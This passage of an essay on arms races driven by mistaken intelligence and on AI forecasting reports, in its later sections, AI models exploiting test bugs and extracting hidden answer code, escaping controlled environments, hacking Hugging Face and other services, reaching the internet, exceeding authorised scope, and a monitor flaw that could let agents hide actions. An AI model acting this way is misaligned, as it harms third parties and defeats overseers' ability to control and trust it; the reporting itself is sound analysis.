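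Better information removed the first reason for the project, but only after the government had spent most of the money. The same information might have had much more effect in the summer of 1942, when the Americans were moving from research to production. Even then, it would probably have delayed the bomb rather than prevented it, since the Americans would still have known that a bomb was feasible and would still have been at war with Japan.

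### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet government announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a 1968 review included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA officer Howard Stoertz identified this as the greatest of the overestimates. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, American newspapers at the time credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers.

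The agencies gradually lowered their estimates of Soviet launchers. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares several of these estimates with the number that later analysis showed the Soviets had.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agencies, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
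| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Most agencies, June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | no figure | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate for the middle of the following year was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

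Analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor from a distance, but very little about whether the Soviets were installing missiles for use. To fill this gap, they relied partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases, according to the foreword to the February 1960 estimate, in the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the weapon was too important for them to refuse.

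The intelligence agencies could also have drawn more from what they failed to find. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. In August the agencies still expected 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, depending on the agency. A footnote in the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records the Army intelligence chief's objection that so much negative evidence was important and that dismissing it led to overestimates. Most of his colleagues thought the missiles might be in places not yet photographed.

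Which view was more reasonable depends on how much of the country they had seen. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the CIA's estimate at the time as 150 launchers by mid-1961, or about 19 complexes of eight launchers each. If the complexes were scattered at random and photographs covered a tenth of the likely territory, the chance of missing all 19 would be about 14 per cent, so finding none would prove little. If photographs covered half the territory, the chance would be about one in 500,000.

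Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to install only a few of their first model of ICBM and wait for a smaller one. The first model was enormous and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts did not know about the decision, and they took continued tests of the first model as a sign that the Soviets would install it widely.

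The Air Force gave the highest figures and held to them longest. Its generals believed the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, not just enough missiles to deter an attack. But the Air Force also operated American bombers and ICBMs, and Parkinson and Potter write that the dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate suited each armed service's short-term interests.

The search for better evidence was dangerous. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August the United States recovered its first usable film from a spy satellite. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the Americans and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the US intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half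 the territory where missiles were most likely to be. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), in the State Department's edition, reports that they had found only five confirmed or possible complexes. They cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and within days the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, published its gist.

The correction removed the supposed Soviet lead as an argument for more American missiles, but it did not reverse decisions the government had already made. In March 1961, six months earlier, President Kennedy had asked Congress to fund more Polaris missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers (McNamara, 1967). In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that month, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara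 explained that planners had to prepare for a "worst plausible case". He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

The missile gap was one of several causes. Both missiles were already in development when Kennedy took office, and the armed services and Congress wanted them for various reasons. Correcting the estimate may even have kept the total down, since some Air Force commanders had hoped for several thousand Minuteman missiles.

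The Soviet force then grew too. Another estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. In a later draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara expected 600 to 700 in fiscal year 1968, somewhat above the intelligence agencies' figure. The Soviets had about 900 by the autumn of 1968, so by then American estimates were too low. Nobody can say how much of this growth was a response to American missiles. Penkovskiy had warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy served the effort. Still, Khrushchev's bluff gave the Americans a reason to build a large force when his own was tiny.

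### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons. His officials had concluded that the weapons had little military use, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It finished destroying its biological stocks in mid-1971.

Meanwhile Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until it agreed in 1971 to negotiate. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, describes what followed in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives. American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. Their governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. But at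 the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which would use genetic engineering to make more effective germs.

There is some evidence that Soviet officials believed the American renunciation was a sham. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories. KGB officers had told all of them at briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, also describes a visit by Soviet officials to former American weapons facilities in August 1972. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, complained that they had seen too little. In slides for CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg calls such visitors "dismissive,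 disdainful".

American intelligence officers may have strengthened this belief. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that these officers spread false stories about a secret American programme after the real one had ended, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). The officers apparently did this partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans. At the least, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought that the United States was doing the same.

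It is less clear that the belief caused the expansion. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known the United States had given up its weapons, even if they did not tell their subordinates. The programme's two main promoters also had their own reasons for expanding it.

One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov had won over the leadership.

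The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. It had produced so little that some officers wanted to close it, and the American renunciation could have strengthened their case. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had merely moved the work to companies and universities. Better information about the closed army laboratories, even from inspections, could not have disproved this.

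The belief may thus have been partly sincere and partly a useful argument. Historians cannot tell how much of it was sincere, because the official archives are closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* explains that Russia has also made it a crime to reveal information about the programme. Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The Soviet government continued to conceal it even then, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

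For about 20 years, the United States made no biological weapons while its main rival ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. American officials publicly voiced suspicion after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, but the United States did not resume production, and it kept its position in the world. It could tolerate suspected and actual cheating because it could already deter attack with nuclear weapons, which fits Barnett and colleagues' rule about substitutes.

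### When better information would have helped

These governments could race without perfect foresight or even a correct view of the present. Compton only had to believe that a bomb was feasible, that it would matter enormously, and that the Germans might be ahead. When a government fears a large enough loss, a small chance of being behind is enough to make it race. But fear led to a race only when officials also thought the weapon was worth pursuing. German scientists doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time, and American officials saw little use for germ weapons.

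Correct information about the rival had its clearest effect in the missile gap, ending the official claim that the Soviets were ahead. It came too late to stop the atomic bomb project, although it changed Rotblat's mind. It did not stop the Soviet biological programme, because the programme's promoters could dismiss or withhold it.

Earlier information would not always have favoured restraint. If Americans had learned in 1975 how large the Soviet biological programme was, some would surely have called for a new one of their own. Information about a rival can also either encourage or discourage restraint in the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

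Three cases cannot show how often such mistakes drive arms races. These are famous because the mistakes were large, and historians write less about estimates that were roughly right. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test came in 1949. All three cases also involve states at war or in the Cold War, and those states may have had more reason to assume the worst than commercial rivals do.

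A rival can correct such a mistake more easily when it can see what the other side is doing. Analysts could count missile complexes in satellite photographs because each one stood in the open for years, while an anthrax factory could pass for a vaccine plant. AI development lies between the two, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not what its owner is training inside.

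## How well AI progress has been foreseen

AI forecasters can check their predictions far more often than the analysts who estimated Soviet missile numbers could, because companies release new models every few months and researchers test them immediately. Forecasters have been broadly right about the direction of progress but often wrong about its speed. There is still little evidence to check predictions about the consequences of advanced AI against, and informed people disagree enormously about what those consequences will be.

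### Smooth trends and sudden scores

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Anyone who had applied that rate in August 2025 would have predicted about 166 for September 2026. (The comparison flatters the trend a little, because Epoch calculated the rate partly from data for the last months of 2025.)

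METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in a human expert's working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers agree that this horizon has grown exponentially, but not on how fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, settled on 4 to 4.5 months.

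These differences greatly change the projected dates. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach longer tasks.

| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 210 days | April 2028 | May 2030 |

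The 12-hour starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its margin of error as 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and it has only guessed how long a person would take on some of those tasks.

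Models have also started to cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had also become harder to measure.

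Scores on individual tests have moved much more abruptly than the index. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system must work out for itself.

| Test | Best score at launch | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025, 50 problems) | 97.6% (corrected set of 43 problems) |
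| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% on the Standard harness, 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness |

OpenAI's headline score of 99.9 per cent relied on a harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that rival developers could not use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The fair figure to compare with the launch score is 62.7 per cent, still more than a hundredfold rise in six months.

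Steady progress can produce jumps like these. Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical problem is 1/(1 + exp(*D* − *C*)), where *D* is the problem's difficulty and *C* is the model's capability, and *C* rises by half a point every month. The score then climbs from 5 to 95 per cent in about 12 months. A year before reaching 5 per cent, it was about 0.01 per cent, so anyone looking at the test results would have seen only failures. A forecaster who predicts the index correctly can therefore still be badly wrong about when models will do well on a particular test.

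### The forecasters' record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gathered 169 people for a tournament on the risks facing humanity, including experts in their fields and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting events. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). By then, 38 of the tournament's questions, on AI and other subjects, had known answers. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

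FRI now surveys a standing panel every month. At the end of 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. The miss was smaller than it looks, because the score came from a subset of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

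Progress again outpaced forecasts in the spring of 2026. The panel's experts predicted that the best time horizon at 80 per cent reliability would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Cotra, who works on such questions professionally, did little better. In January she predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by December, but by early March she already thought this was much too low.

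But forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and progress fell well short. At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "general AI" was 2031. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, although scores had risen sharply in between. One possible reason is that the Metaculus definition also requires a robot that can assemble a model car from written instructions, and better mathematics scores are little evidence of that ability.

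The AI Futures Project has checked its own forecasts more openly than most forecasters. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, though most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

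Then METR investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration and calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. (By similar arithmetic, METR's range gives about 1.2 to 2.4 times.) They called this result, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, "very unexpected". In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. In November they all expected this in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

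In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Released models alone still fit a steady trend with one jump, so public information would not have revealed the change. Mowshowitz was surprised that others were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same for months. Outsiders cannot check the whole case, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks before publication.

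In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence very differently, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own employees' work. At 80 per cent reliability, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers choose tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and real research is messier. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so both he and METR could be right about the companies they studied.

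### Dates for different milestones

Forecasts of "AGI" differ partly because people define it differently. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a system that does better than about nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. Combining these forecasts gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

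The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate in the 2022 survey. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave the same odds by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap reflects how people answer surveys more than anything about AI.

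Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in October 2026 that AI able to build its own successors was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he relied partly on a new test of "research taste", which covers designing experiments and interpreting results but not choosing which problem to work on.

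| Forecaster | Milestone | Middle or most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Jack Clark, October 2026 | AI can fully improve itself | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats about nine in ten professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
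| FRI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI can do every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI can do every job | 2116 |

Several rows could be true at once. AI might replace programmers and researchers at one company years before it could outperform lawyers and managers everywhere. But most of FRI's experts would reject the AI Futures Project's timetable, in which superintelligence follows soon after automated research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from laboratory leaders. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement among the experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

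METR's findings came out after the panel's survey, and some panelists have probably changed their minds since. But people who follow the subject closely still disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below one half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. The post also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

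### Danger and value

People have had no comparable chance to learn from mistaken forecasts of catastrophe. FRI asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median answers from the experts.

| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
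| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Another group of experts sounds far more alarmed, but they counted much smaller harms as catastrophes. In late 2025 they rated 24 risks from AI in three anonymous rounds, revising their answers after seeing one another's reasoning, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports that they thought 18 of these risks were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars or a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people.

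FRI also asked its experts about an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage, and their answers imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031. Much of the apparent gap between the groups therefore comes from different definitions. The experts who rated the 24 risks still look more pessimistic, since they gave many separate risks a chance of more than 10 per cent each, but they were imagining a world in which no one took precautions.

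The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treated several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. METR's later findings make a plateau look less likely, at least for 2027. The report also judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. It found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, with some considering it implausible.

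The value of advanced AI is nearly as uncertain. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports what experts expect if progress is rapid. The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 per cent recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10 per cent or more. The experts also expect American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100, ten years more than if progress is slow.

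Growth of 5 per cent would put real pressure on a country that held back. If that country kept growing at 2 per cent while an equally rich rival grew at 5, it would be a quarter poorer than the rival after ten years. But this pressure to adopt a useful technology would build slowly, whereas advocates of a race to ASI assume a sudden, decisive advantage, a forecast that the median expert does not share.

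### What the technical evidence leaves open

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that more technical expertise would not end such disputes, because they rest on views about history and technological change. Everyone in the debate has to take a view, at least implicitly, on whether intelligence is possible without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will overcome the obstacles to it.

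The question about biology matters least to the claim that AI development is inevitable, because a firm that wants its accounts done will buy a machine that does them whether or not philosophers consider it intelligent. Time frames matter more. Fisher and Severini contrast Kurzweil, who plots a single trend from the Big Bang to the 2040s, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refuses to forecast AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead.

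Forecasters disagree about whether obstacles will slow technological progress. Ray Kurzweil believes that technology as a whole grows exponentially. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the same history is the middle of an S-curve, which will flatten. Neither kind of curve has a good record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

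It is hard to tell from data whether progress is exponential or follows an S-curve, because the two look alike at first. A standard logistic S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10 per cent lower. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, that gap amounts to a delay of about 18 days, which nobody could detect when the margin of error on a single model runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even halfway to the ceiling, the delay is only four months.

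But Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that evidence cannot settle the question. They cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so researchers must double their effort in that time to keep progress constant. METR's study of Anthropic bears directly on whether AI can supply that extra effort. If the acceleration continues for several more years, the view that obstacles always stop such acceleration will become very hard to defend. One year of acceleration is not enough to reject that view, and the public version of the study omits the analysis of bottlenecks.

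Surveys have the same problem. Bostrom used them in *Superintelligence* to avoid relying on Kurzweil's laws of history. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the surveyors had organised, and attendees may already have shared Kurzweil's outlook.

### Racing on partial foresight

A company deciding whether to train its next model can infer from the trends that more investment will probably buy a better one. That is enough foresight to continue one step at a time, without knowing when ASI will arrive. The company cannot estimate the danger nearly as well, and in some of the models and experiments described earlier, not knowing the danger sustains a race. Profit-seeking firms may gamble that a hazard is low, the most optimistic developer may go ahead alone, and students who did not know the threshold for disaster stopped contributing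 to prevent it.

Poor foresight of danger does not always lead to racing, because a high enough average estimate of the risk can justify restraint even when nobody is sure of it. In the earlier illustration, where a catastrophe was worth −10, a leader 90 per cent sure of winning would prefer mutual restraint if the chance of catastrophe was above 7 per cent. The FRI experts' figures for rapid progress fall on either side of that threshold, at 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. In this illustration, whose numbers are invented, a leader could therefore accept the panel's forecasts and still be unsure whether to race.

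The spread of dates also makes confident claims hard to defend. The claim that ASI is inevitable within five years conflicts with the median forecasts of most of these groups. Anyone who claims it is certainly decades away has to explain why FRI's experts have so often underestimated the next year's results. Popper's argument about future knowledge gives a reason to expect such forecasting to be difficult.

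The claim that AI development cannot be prevented requires a different kind of forecast, of what would happen if governments or companies tried to stop it. The AI Futures Project's earliest dates assume that they do not try. FRI's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would fall far short of preventing development, but it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that governments can do nothing.

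Forecasters have little track record on such conditional questions. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when FRI tested them about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse. FRI is working on a new test. Governments may restrict AI when the danger already looks severe, so even forecasters who score well on that test would find it difficult to separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the danger that prompted it.

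## What AI developers and governments said and did in 2025 and 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work on new models without any promise that their competitors would do the same. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have paused. But the pauses are an imperfect test of the claim that competitors cannot hold back, because they were short and each covered only part of a company's work.

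### What stopped, and what the companies had just learned

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which models it was testing broke out of a controlled environment. The models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

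On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

The next month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws and blocking internet access.

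The table lists the main interruptions at both companies.

| Company and date (2026) | What stopped | How long | What it had just learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra might be "Critical" |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
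| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version came out by late November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
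| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |

The August entry for Anthropic comes from its own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The information about the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on 28 September.

In every row except the last, a company had just learned something alarming about its own systems, while the competition it faced had hardly changed. This suggests that evidence of danger affects what developers do, contrary to Tan's model, in which a player who is sure that its rival will deploy ignores the size of the catastrophe. But in these cases the company itself faced part of the danger. A developer whose model hacks strangers can expect lawsuits and investigations, so it has a selfish reason to pause until it has fixed the problem, even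 if it trusts none of its rivals.

Outsiders have few ways to check that the leaks are fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

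Pauses this short set a company back a little. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, an 11-day pause makes that length about 6 per cent shorter than it would have been, and a six-week pause makes it about 21 per cent shorter. The actual loss is probably smaller when other research continues. OpenAI nevertheless described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work in August.

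### The proposals to slow down

According to Pluralsight's *What's missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the technical tools and institutions that would make it possible to slow automated AI research later. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

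Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

Amodei argued for slowing down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that AI was helping to improve itself. He thought that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used it well, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In his view, the models of 2023, when others had called for a pause, were too weak to act coherently in the world or carry out significant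 cyberattacks.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Dario Amodei's proposal. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if no one else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. The third step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

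Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed in the right direction and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

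They had agreed to much less than a slowdown. Altman matched only one specific promise, the one about evaluators, which need not delay a model at all. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced at least some form of embedded evaluators by early December. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release protects customers and potential victims of misuse, but the company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

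Competition law is another obstacle to an agreement, since a deal between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei asked for an exemption. Altman wanted federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for them or for an exemption before starting work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

### The pressure to continue

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February 2026. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before developing more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually clear evidence of competitive pressure, because under its written policy, whether Anthropic pauses depends partly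 on its rivals' progress.

Investors add to the pressure. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth was in those shares. Politicians know that a long slowdown in AI development would hurt many people who know little about AI.

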